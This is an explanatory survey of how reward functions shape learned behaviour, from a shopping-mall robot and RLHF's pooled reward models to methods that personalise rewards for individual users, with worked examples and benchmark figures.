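An experiment in a Japanese shopping mall shows how much the designer's choice of reward function can matter. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) installed a small humanoid robot called Sota that gave directions and chatted with visitors. It had six styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. The researchers ran the same learner with three rewards. The first gave a point if the visitor rated the conversation 6 or 7 out of 7, the second if the conversation ended with a farewell or thanks, and the third if it included at least two exchanges. Visitors gave their ratings on a tablet, while three of the researchers watched by video and voted on whether the conversation met the other two criteria.

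The learner used Thompson sampling. It kept an estimate of each style's success rate and of how uncertain that estimate was. Before each conversation, it drew a plausible success rate for every style and used the style with the highest draw. Styles it had rarely tried had uncertain estimates, so it might still choose them. There were about 480 conversations for each reward.

| A point for | Style chosen most often | Style with the highest success rate |
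|---|---|---|
| A high rating | Normal speed, detailed (50.0%) | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) |
| A farewell or thanks | Normal speed, concise (30.8%) | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) |
| At least two exchanges | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

Sota's use of detailed speech at normal speed varied most with the reward. Sota chose it in 50.0 per cent of conversations when the reward was for a high rating, but in 3.9 per cent when it was for two exchanges. It chose fast, detailed speech in 25.1 per cent of conversations when the reward was for two exchanges, but in 1.7 per cent when it was for a polite ending. Song and colleagues suggest that detailed answers make conversations longer and a clean ending less likely. This can't be the whole explanation, since detailed answers at normal speed led to a polite ending 36.2 per cent of the time.

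This is stronger evidence about the effect of reward than the Nexi study, because no trainer set up different lessons for each behaviour. The robot, learner and actions stayed the same. But the researchers did not randomly assign visitors, ran two rewards at a time on different floors, and trained only one policy per reward. When the goal was two exchanges, slow, concise speech succeeded 59.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as the winner, so a repeat might well have reversed their order.

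All visitors trained a shared policy, so the experiment did not test personalisation. Song and colleagues later analysed the ratings and found that detailed answers at normal speed worked particularly well for people who had come alone. A policy that works well on average may therefore be a poor fit for some visitors.

### Letting users set the goal

Some methods learn the reward function from the user. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey let a person teach a robot arm by guiding it through a task, pushing it when part of a movement goes wrong, or ranking several of its attempts. When the person demonstrates or corrects a movement, the software generates slightly altered copies of it and trains a neural network, which serves as the reward model, to score the person's version higher than the copies.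 An optimiser then searches for the movement with the highest score, so the robot doesn't need hours of trial and error beside a person.

If two users carry a chair leg at different angles, the arm learns a different goal from each, even if no engineer listed "angle" as something people might care about. In Mehta and Losey's user study, participants preferred this method to the alternatives, and the robot's movements matched their intentions better. However, a user who guides the arm by hand shows it the whole movement, which gives it much more information than a reward would.

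Pairwise comparison, in which a user watches two movements and picks the better one, requires less effort. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes systems that learn a personal reward from a few such choices. It also notes that users of a physical robot may have preferences about how much force it applies, for example when it helps someone stand up.

Even simple choices can be too much work for the people who most need an assistive robot. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how fast a kitchen robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how far away it should stay. The participants watched videos of the robot fetching objects, and each tried three methods of expressing their preferences.

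| Method | Average time | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 minutes 10 seconds | Yes |
| Free comments, spoken or typed | 6 minutes 16 seconds | Yes |
| Comparing every pair of options | 30 minutes (time limit) | No, about 41 of 153 comparisons |

At that pace, the full set of comparisons would have taken almost two hours. Participants also reported far more effort and frustration with the comparisons than with free comments. But a system can fit a reward model without having users compare every pair, and many systems pick the most informative comparisons. Shankar and colleagues argue that even these systems demand too much of such users, though they did not test one.

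The researchers used a language model to turn the free comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the side of a user who disliked having the robot in their personal space. The method used no reward. Participants largely approved of the rules produced from their own comments, and three occupational therapists judged them safe, though the robot never ran the finished rules. Participants also didn't compare their own rules with someone else's, so they may have approved partly because the rules were sensible for almost anyone.

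Unlike the children who met Tega, these users chose what they wanted, which took them about six minutes. A questionnaire was quicker for a few known settings. Reward seems more useful when people recognise behaviour they like but can't easily describe it, or when their preferences concern details that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire.

Instructions can adjust some details of how a robot does a task. In *TacStyle* (2026), a robot learns different styles of doing a task from demonstrations, such as pushing a door slowly or forcefully. A user can then ask it to close the door "more gently than before", and it adjusts without learning a new policy from reward. *Assessing Policy Updates* also avoids retraining a policy for each user, by selecting from a bank of policies trained in advance.

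### Several users of one robot

*Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) gives each user a private key that makes a shared policy behave as that user wants. The researchers had 12 people each order a sandwich and trained the robot to make it. They then ran the robot with the user's own key, a random key and a key that differed by a single digit, to see whether the right key produced the user's sandwich and whether a wrong key revealed it. This is similar to comparing a user's own policy with a stranger's, but the test scored the order of the ingredients, not whether anyone preferred the result. The users also stated their orders directly rather than rewarding the robot until it learned them. In simulation, performance held steady up to about 16 users, which is enough for most homes, and then declined.

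If a shared policy has no key or other way to tell users apart, their preferences can conflict. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) describes simulations in which scripted users correct one shared policy for delivering an object past a wall. One user prefers the low gap in the wall and another prefers the high gap. A third wants the object put down just outside the target area, so a robot that obeys this user fails the task. The researchers study how to remove one user's corrections from what the robot has learned. With a separate learner for each user, as Cobot had, an owner could delete that user's policy, but each new user would have to teach the robot from the beginning.

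## Learned reward models and the turn to one reward for everyone, 2017 to 2023

Cobot, Nexi and Tega could learn only from behaviour that a person was there to react to. That is enough for a robot with four actions, but an agent learning an Atari video game from the screen may need thousands of hours of play, more than anyone will watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which behaviour a person would prefer. The agent learned from these predictions, and people judged less than 1 per cent of its behaviour.

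### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed a rater two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. The rater picked the better one, called it a tie or said they couldn't tell. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

The reward model gives each step of a clip a reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns them into the probability that the rater prefers the first:

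P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their total rewards. It is 50 per cent when the totals are equal, 73 per cent when the first option leads by 1 and 88 per cent when it leads by 2. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability it gives to the choices raters made.

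Some inconsistency in a rater's choices is useful. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a rater always picks A over B, it is unclear whether A is slightly or far better, whereas if the rater occasionally picks B, the two must be close.

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and changes its policy to raise the predicted reward. The software sends a rater pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. It also refits the reward model to the growing set of comparisons. The rater has to keep comparing new clips because the agent soon reaches situations that the early clips didn't show. When the researchers used only a simulated rater's comparisons from the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not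 to score them, which led to endless rallies.

### New behaviours from an hour of feedback

Christiano and colleagues first taught standard tasks, mostly with contractors as raters, and then taught three new behaviours themselves, with the same settings.

| Behaviour | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Each of eight simulated robot tasks, such as moving to the right | 700 |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 |
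| Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, doing backflips | 900 |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged one, moving forward on one leg | 800 |
| A car in the game Enduro keeping level with other cars | about 1,300 |

The backflips and the one-legged run each took less than an hour of a person's time to teach. Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to land upright and flip again, although nobody knew how to write a reward function for that.

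Hopper and Enduro each provide a pair of agents trained on different people's preferences. Contractors preferred clips in which Hopper moved to the right, while the researchers preferred clips in which it flipped. In Enduro, contractors rewarded overtaking, while the researchers rewarded staying level. The body or game and the learning method stayed the same within each pair. The raters could influence the agent only through their choices, unlike Knox, who moved the object that Nexi was reacting to. The number of clip comparisons differed, and each result with human raters comes from a single run, but chance could not plausibly explain why one Hopper hopped and the other did backflips.

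These agents also gave heavy weight to future reward, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995. Like Knox and Stone in their continuing task, Christiano and colleagues made sure that nothing the agent did could stop it receiving reward, but for a different reason. If a simulation stops whenever the robot falls, the agent can learn that falling matters without any rater's help.

### From video clips to written answers

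Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model that continues a piece of text. Raters picked the best of four continuations, looking for a positive tone for one version of the model and vivid physical description for another. After about 5,000 comparisons for each, people preferred the new model to the original 88 per cent of the time for tone and 86 per cent for description. Here too, one model learned two behaviours from two rewards, but the difference came from the raters' instructions, not their tastes.

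Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The policy is the language model itself, and it learns to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that response, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely has 2.3β subtracted from its score. Averaged over the model's responses, the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without the penalty, the model can start producing incoherent text that the reward model was never trained to score. The penalty also limits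 how much any reward, including a personal one, can change the model's behaviour.

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the starting model. Small differences between two users' models would therefore be weak evidence that the users themselves differ.

### One reward for forty raters

OpenAI produced the InstructGPT models by applying RLHF to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to a prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted one reward model to all the pairs.

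The method does not require one reward model for everyone. Training minimises a sum over comparisons, so an engineer who keeps only one rater's comparisons gets that rater's reward model. Cobot's designers had done the equivalent by giving every chat-room user a separate learner. Doing this with language models would have taken a lot of computing. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that training a single summarising model against its reward took about 320 GPU-days, or 320 days on one graphics processor. The raters were also separate from the users. They were paid to judge answers to other people's prompts under OpenAI's instructions, and OpenAI wanted a model it could offer to all its customers.

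The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group whose labels were kept out of training agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The first figure could reflect either errors or sincere disagreement. Raters who share one standard would agree on about 73 per cent of pairs if each made a mistake about one time in six. Raters who never made mistakes would agree just as often if, on every pair, about a sixth of them preferred the other response. Pooling the labels would remove errors in the first case but overrule people in the second. Asking the same person the same question twice would help to distinguish the two cases, but most of the comparisons were labelled only once.

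The standard model assumes the first case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists this assumption among the method's main difficulties. Even real mistakes by raters may not cancel out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyses a set of harm ratings in which the least consistent raters were also the most lenient, so counting everyone equally made the pooled judgment more lenient.

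OpenAI's researchers tested whether the pooled reward carried over to other people. They trained reward models on comparisons from four fifths of the contractors and predicted the choices of the rest. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent for contractors whose comparisons were used in training. The drop was small, but the contractors had a lot in common. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. The researchers wrote that no system can suit everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that adapt to particular groups. Methods for individual users appeared from 2023 onwards.

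### What pooling costs when tastes differ

Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer short answers and 40 per cent prefer long ones, and a reward model learns from all of them without knowing which user made each choice. To predict this split under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model must score short answers higher than long ones by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy that only maximises this reward always gives short answers. The gap would be wider if 90 per cent of users preferred short answers, but the policy would be the same.

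The penalty reduces this effect. At the optimum, the probability of a response is proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). If the starting model gives short and long answers equally often, a model trained to this optimum answers briefly 60 per cent of the time at β = 1, 98 per cent at β = 0.1 and more than 99.9 per cent at β = 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty, under which the model's answers match the proportions in the raters' preferences. The model then still gives some answers that the minority prefers, but it doesn't direct them to the minority. If 60 per cent of users prefer brief answers and the model answers briefly 60 per cent of the time whoever is asking, a random user gets the preferred length with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always answering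 briefly would raise this to 0.60, and a model that knew who was asking could reach 1.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the losses add up over several preferences. If users split 60 to 40 on formality and tone as well as on length, and the three preferences are independent, a model that follows the majority on each suits only 22 per cent of users on all three.

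### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. With more than two possible answers, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia deliberately chose a Borda rule for combining policies, but in RLHF the rule is a by-product of the fitting procedure.

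Suppose the model can also give a long answer that opens with a summary. The 60 per cent who like short answers rank the short answer first, the long answer with a summary second and the plain long answer last. The other 40 per cent rank the long answer with a summary first, the plain long answer second and the short answer last.

| Answer | Beats short | Beats summary first | Beats plain long | Borda count |
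|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Summary first | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Plain long | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

The summary-first answer gets the highest reward, although 60 per cent of users prefer the short one. In the best possible fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average, so answers with higher average win rates get higher rewards. Here the fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of users prefer the summary-first answer to the short one, when only 40 per cent do. This error comes from fitting one set of rewards that also accounts for how often the summary-first answer beats the plain long one. Without the plain long answer, the short answer would get the highest reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so a real reward model will rank answers by average win rate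 only roughly.

This can help minorities if the majority finds their favourite answer tolerable, since a Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. It hurts them if they need something that mildly annoys everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. Suppose 20 per cent of students are poor and gain 10 points each from hearing about the grant, while the others lose 1 point each because the information is irrelevant to them. Mentioning the grant gains students 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

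Comparisons record which option a user prefers, but not how strongly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that when users differ, no method given only one comparison per user can always recover the policy with the highest average benefit, and that RLHF's worst case is much worse than that of the best alternative. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences risks giving the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

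Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 per cent in the example claim to like the summary-first answer least, its Borda count drops to 0.4 and the short answer wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied real comparisons, half of which judged how helpful a chatbot's replies were and half how harmless. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained only on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful reply for 52.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness half and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both. They then trained models that predict a range of scores for each reply. A reply that one set of raters loves and another strongly rejects gets a wide range, which preserves information about the disagreement that an average would lose. Ranking replies by the bottom of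 the range cut the rate from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent in one version, without making the model worse at judging helpfulness.

### The case for pooling

One reason to pool raters' comparisons is that a reward model needs a lot of data. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Dividing a data set equally among 40 raters undoes more than five doublings, so each personal model would lose about 6 points if the trend held for such small sets. Fitting the model to one person's tastes would have to make up for that loss, and it might not if those tastes are ordinary.

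Pooling also protects against individual mistakes. On questions with several raters, the most common answer among three of them matched the researchers' own choice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a single rater. The figure would have risen to 81 per cent if mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every question. A single malicious rater is easier to contain. If one of 40 equally active raters always prefers the dangerous answer and the rest never do, the pooled reward still favours the safe one by ln 39, or about 3.7. A personal reward model for that rater would have no other votes to offset theirs. A coordinated group is harder to outvote, particularly when most comparisons have a single label.

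The argument from shared standards applies even to users who know exactly what they want. A summary that invents facts is bad even if a particular reader enjoys it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters, gave them written criteria and dismissed the worst performers. They warned that this approach would be wrong for tasks where people disagree about what good behaviour is, and that the people affected should then help define it.

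Most tasks combine qualities that call for shared standards, such as accuracy, with qualities that can be left to the reader, such as length. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) therefore recommends collecting judgments on different qualities in different ways, instead of asking raters which answer is better overall. A developer could then use the same accuracy reward for everyone and personalise the reward for length, but would still have to decide how much weight to give each when a reader wants an answer too short to be accurate.

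## Reward models for individual users of language models, 2023 to 2026

To personalise the reward for something like length, a developer must find out how much each user cares about it. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that training a separate model for each user would typically take thousands of comparisons from each person. Researchers have therefore tried to learn most of the reward model from many people's data, and only a small part from each individual user's.

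### Asking for more or less of an attribute

Engineers who know how users' tastes differ can build those differences into the reward in advance. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) did this for a simulated walking robot, robot arm, car and snake. The walking robot's attributes were step size and softness of movement, since its owner might want it to tread more softly at night.

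In the more successful of their two methods, developers rank clips of movement by attributes such as softness and step size, and a network learns from the rankings to score any movement on each attribute. About 200 clips were enough for two attributes. A second network learns a reward function that takes target scores as input and gives the most reward to movements that match them. The user watches the robot and asks for more or less of an attribute, and the software changes the target and updates the policy. Each request halves the range of possible target values.

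Guan and colleagues drew 20 target behaviours at random for each simulation and counted the requests needed to reach them. Their methods, when they succeeded, needed between 2.5 and 12 requests on average. Learning from pairwise comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had done, took 85 to 162 comparisons for the robot, the arm and the car, and almost never worked for the snake. A comparison shows which clip the user prefers, but not whether softness or step size was the reason. However, every target combined attributes that the developers had already labelled, so a user who wanted something else could not have asked for it.

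Personalized Soups and Rewarded Soups also start from known attributes. Engineers train one policy for each attribute, such as brevity or warmth, and then average the policies' parameters in the proportions a user wants. For a user who wants 70 per cent brevity and 30 per cent warmth, each parameter of the merged model is 0.7 times its value in the brief model plus 0.3 times its value in the warm one. Averaging requires no comparisons or further training, but the user has to know and state the right proportions.

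### User weights on shared features

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, learns both the attributes and the proportions from people's choices. So does a similar method that Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe. Each answer y to a prompt x gets several scores, called features, and a user's reward is the weighted sum of these scores:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

The reward for an answer is the dot product of the user's weights, w, and the answer's features, φ. Only the weights differ between users. The software learns both the weights and the features from comparisons labelled with the identity of the person who made them. A pooled reward model ignores that identity. For a new user, the software keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as ordinary RLHF.

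Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, and Ines is a new user with weights of (0, 0). She sees two answers to the same question. The first scores 1 point higher for brevity and 0.5 lower for warmth, so the feature difference, d, is (1, −0.5). The model gives her a 50 per cent chance of preferring either answer. She picks the first, and the software moves her weights in the direction that makes this choice more probable:

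w ← w + α(1 − p)d

Here p is the probability the model had assigned to her choice, and α is the step size. With α = 1, her weights become (0.5, −0.25). The first answer's reward is now higher than the second's by 0.5 × 1 + (−0.25) × (−0.5) = 0.625, so the predicted chance that she prefers it rises from 0.50 to about 0.65. If Omar sees the same pair and picks the other answer, his weights become (−0.5, 0.25), and the predicted chance that he prefers the first answer falls to 0.35. The two users had the same question, answers, features, starting weights and algorithm, so only their choices account for the difference.

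A single choice can make the model's predictions wrong. The model now predicts that Ines slightly dislikes warmth, although she may have accepted a cold answer because it was short. If she next sees two equally short answers that differ by 1 point in warmth, the model predicts only a 44 per cent chance that she will pick the warmer one. If she does pick it, her weights become (0.5, 0.31), and the model predicts that she likes both qualities.

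PReF therefore uses each reply to choose the next question, selecting the pair of answers whose reward difference is still most uncertain. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights. With simulated users, the personal reward model outperformed a pooled one after five questions.

Unlike brevity and warmth, the learned features have no names, and different sets of features can make identical predictions. For example, Ines's weights of (0.5, −0.25) on brevity and warmth are equivalent to weights of 0.125 on "brevity plus warmth" and 0.375 on "brevity minus warmth". Users would therefore learn little from looking up their own weights. LoRe requires the weights to be positive or zero and to add up to 1, so it could represent Ines's dislike of warmth only if one of the shared features rewarded coldness.

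*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in this design. The design estimates each new user's weights without using what is known about how preferences tend to go together, and it produces a single set of weights with no indication of how reliable they are. The second criticism applies less to PReF, which calculates its uncertainty, though only to choose the next question.

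### Getting different answers from one model

A reward model only scores answers, so a separate step has to turn the scores into behaviour. PReF leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and uses the personal reward to steer the model while it answers. The simplest way to do this is to generate several answers and return the one with the highest reward.

Suppose a chatbot writes two answers, one with features (1, 0.2) and the other with features (0.3, 0.9). With the weights from their first choices, Ines's rewards are 0.45 and −0.08, so she gets the first answer, which is short. Omar's are −0.45 and 0.08, so he gets the second, which is warm. The chatbot and the two candidates are the same for both users, so this is very close to changing only the reward. But the reward only ranks answers the chatbot has already written, so if both are long, no set of weights will give Ines a short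 one.

For LoRe, Bose and colleagues propose training one policy for each shared feature and merging the policies according to each user's weights, as the two soup methods do. A few policies could then serve any number of users. Users would no longer have to state their weights, because the software would infer them from comparisons.

### Learning more from fewer choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a method called VPL, which represents a user's tastes as a hidden vector that an encoder network estimates from a few of the user's comparisons. The reward model takes both the vector and the answer as inputs, and can combine them in ways that a weighted sum cannot. During training, VPL adds random noise to the vector so that the reward model also gives sensible scores for users who were not in the training data.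 The policy takes the vector as an input too, much as *BFM-Zero*'s policy did, so engineers train it only once.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, again give each user weights on shared features, but they learn a new user's starting weights from training users. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, takes each training user in turn, adjusts the starting weights by one step using a tenth of that person's comparisons, and tests the result on the remaining comparisons. It then revises the starting weights and the features so that this single step works better for the next users. If most people like brief answers, for example, Ines might start at (0.4, 0) instead of (0, 0), and her first choice would move her weights to about (0.80, −0.20).

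Cai and colleagues also give extra influence to users in the training data whose choices the model predicts badly. Otherwise, the easiest way to raise average accuracy would be to find a starting point that suits people with common tastes but not everyone else.

### Written criteria and changing parameters

A person's weights may also depend on the subject. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write out its reasons before giving a reward. The model reads a user's past choices, describes what the person seems to want in the current situation, lists criteria with points for each, and scores the answers against them. For one user's request for music, it gave 30 of 100 points to helpfulness and 20 to accuracy. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, it added a criterion worth 15 points for openness to philosophical argument.

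The model learned first from examples of such reasoning and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for picking the answer the user had picked and for covering preferences the user had stated. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, the model predicted 59.8 per cent of users' choices correctly from one past choice, 64.6 per cent from two and 72.7 per cent from three. A fourth made no difference. A pooled reward model scored 67.2 per cent on the same data, so personalising from one or two choices was less accurate than not personalising.

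Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, published in September, store a user's choices in the reward model's parameters. Their method, P-TTT, updates one set of parameters, W, after each comparison:

W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected answers, v points in the direction of higher reward, and η is the step size. The update raises the reward for answers that resemble the chosen one and lowers it for those that resemble the rejected one. It needs only one pass through the network and no conventional training. Scoring answers this way was 6 to 10 times as fast as retraining the reward model for each user.

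| Method | What differs between users | What a new user provides | How answers become personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Behavioral Attributes | Target strength of each attribute | About 3 to 12 requests | Software updates the policy after each request |
| Personalized Soups, Rewarded Soups | Mixing proportions | The proportions, but no comparisons | Software merges trained policies |
| PReF | Weights on shared features | 10 to 20 comparisons | Reward steers the model as it answers |
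| LoRe | Weights on shared features | A few comparisons | Software merges trained policies |
| VPL | Vector inferred from choices | A few comparisons | One policy takes the vector as an input |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Weights, from a learned starting point | About three conversations or 50 comparisons in tests | Tested only on ranking answers |
| P-GenRM | Written description and criteria | Three comparisons | One policy reads past choices in its prompt |
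| P-TTT | Some of the reward model's parameters | No fixed number, with one update for each | Tested only on ranking answers |

Few of these methods change only the reward. A policy trained with P-GenRM also takes the user's past choices as input, so it could answer two people differently even if their rewards were identical. VPL's policy takes the user's vector as input. With merging, the reward determines the proportions, but each user gets different parameters. PReF comes closest to changing only the reward, although its users answer different questions because each reply determines the next question.

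### Large gains with simulated users, small ones with real people

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated preferences. Guan and colleagues drew their targets at random, and Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the users in one of their data sets. Wang and colleagues used three data sets of constructed users, two of them from the work on VPL. Cai and colleagues instead used real people's choices from two sources. One was PRISM, in which people from many backgrounds rated chatbots' replies to them, and the other was a collection of human judgments about summaries of Reddit posts.

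The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly. The figures for simulated users come from Wang and colleagues' tests with a small language model, and those for real people come from Cai and colleagues.

| Data set | Users | Pooled reward | Meta Reward Modeling | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | Simulated | 49.9 | 69.6 | 75.4 |
| UF-P-4 | Simulated | 58.4 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
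| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 48.8 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| PRISM | 1,287 people | 64.4 | 64.9 | – |
| Reddit summaries | 40 people | 67.8 | 68.8 | – |

Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled reward by almost 20 percentage points on UF-P-2 but by only half a point on PRISM. With a newer underlying model it reached 65.3 per cent on PRISM, though most of the other methods in that comparison did not use the newer model. VPL scored 64.3 per cent and LoRe 63.0, so neither improved on the pooled reward.

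The pooled model scores no better than chance on UF-P-2, which suggests that the dataset's simulated users disagree about evenly on most pairs. Their preferences cancel out, as Ines's and Omar's did when they shared a robot, so a personal reward model has the most room to improve on the pooled one. But real people often want the same thing, such as a correct answer, and a pooled model already captures that.

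Another explanation is that the real users gave too little feedback. They averaged six conversations each on PRISM, and Cai and colleagues kept half of each person's data for testing. When the researchers fitted each user's weights without the learned starting point, accuracy fell from 64.8 to 63.1 per cent, below that of the pooled reward. Using more than two shared features brought no noticeable benefit, perhaps because these people's tastes differ in few ways or because the data were too sparse to reveal more.

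Accuracy also differed widely between people, which the averages don't show. Meta Reward Modeling predicted only about 38 per cent of choices correctly for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst. Some of these users probably scored low by chance, since a score based on so few conversations varies a lot. Giving more weight to hard-to-predict users raised the figure by less than one percentage point.

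The evidence for P-GenRM from real choices is stronger, although Zhang, Lin and colleagues used data that earlier researchers had filtered to favour questions on which people's tastes differ. P-GenRM beat a pooled reward model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and by 2 points on PRISM. In something close to a test with a stranger's reward, they also had the model score answers using the preferences of eight similar users instead of the user's own. Accuracy fell from 72.7 to 66.9 per cent on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3 to 57.7 per cent on PRISM, so the user's own choices provided information that even similar people's choices did not. Accuracy was highest, at 75.9 and 68.1 per cent, when they averaged scores based on 16 sets of the user's own criteria with scores from the eight similar users.

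### A benchmark based on what each user asked for

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions that people had asked online about the arts, lifestyle and society. An existing data set lists what each person needed from an answer. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. The people who asked the questions never chose between the answers.

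Gemini 3 Flash reached the highest accuracy in any subject, 75.94 per cent on the lifestyle questions, and scored 75.51 per cent on society and 72.36 per cent on the arts. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models struggle with personalisation, but Gemini 3 Flash was given no information about the user beyond the question. Its scores therefore measure how often a generally sensible choice matches what a particular person wants. The chosen answers may also have been identifiable by their general quality, since human annotators rated them 4.9 or higher out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6.

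When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the personal criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent, which they treat as the upper limit. The high accuracy is unsurprising because the same model had written the answers to fit or avoid those criteria, but it does show that the difficult part is finding out what the user wants.

The benchmark is a poor test of personal reward models because it has only one question from each person. VPL, for example, could not infer a vector from past comparisons, so the researchers gave it a written profile instead. VPL scored 63 to 71 per cent, and other personal methods scored 52 to 69 per cent.

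Ma and colleagues also trained small policies against six general reward models, to test whether the reward models that scored higher on the benchmark led to better answers. The rank correlation was only 0.37, which could easily be due to chance with six models. It was higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but too low to support the paper's description of the benchmark as "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

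### Giving the model text instead

A simpler alternative to all of these methods is to put a user's instructions, profile or past choices into the prompt as text. This requires no training, and the user can read and correct the text. Someone who wants short answers can say so in three words, whereas a reward model might need ten comparisons to learn that preference. Guan and colleagues' results support this argument, since their users reached a target much faster by naming an attribute than by comparing clips.

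Text about real users can also improve predictions of their choices. Zhang, Lin and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to predict choices on part of PRISM. It was right 62.4 per cent of the time with no information about the user and 64.2 per cent with the user's own instructions about style. Adding the importance the user gave to different qualities and a description inferred from past choices raised this to 66.2 per cent. In Cai and colleagues' tests, a trained reward model with a written description of the user scored 64.4 per cent on PRISM, within one percentage point of Meta Reward Modeling's score.

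One argument for a personal reward is that some models interpret a user's past choices badly. Wang and colleagues gave small language models a list of a user's earlier comparisons and trained them to predict the next one. They then swapped the labels, so that every chosen answer appeared as rejected and vice versa. The list now described someone with the opposite tastes, but 85.95 per cent of the initially correct predictions stayed the same. With P-TTT, 77.81 per cent of initially correct predictions changed.

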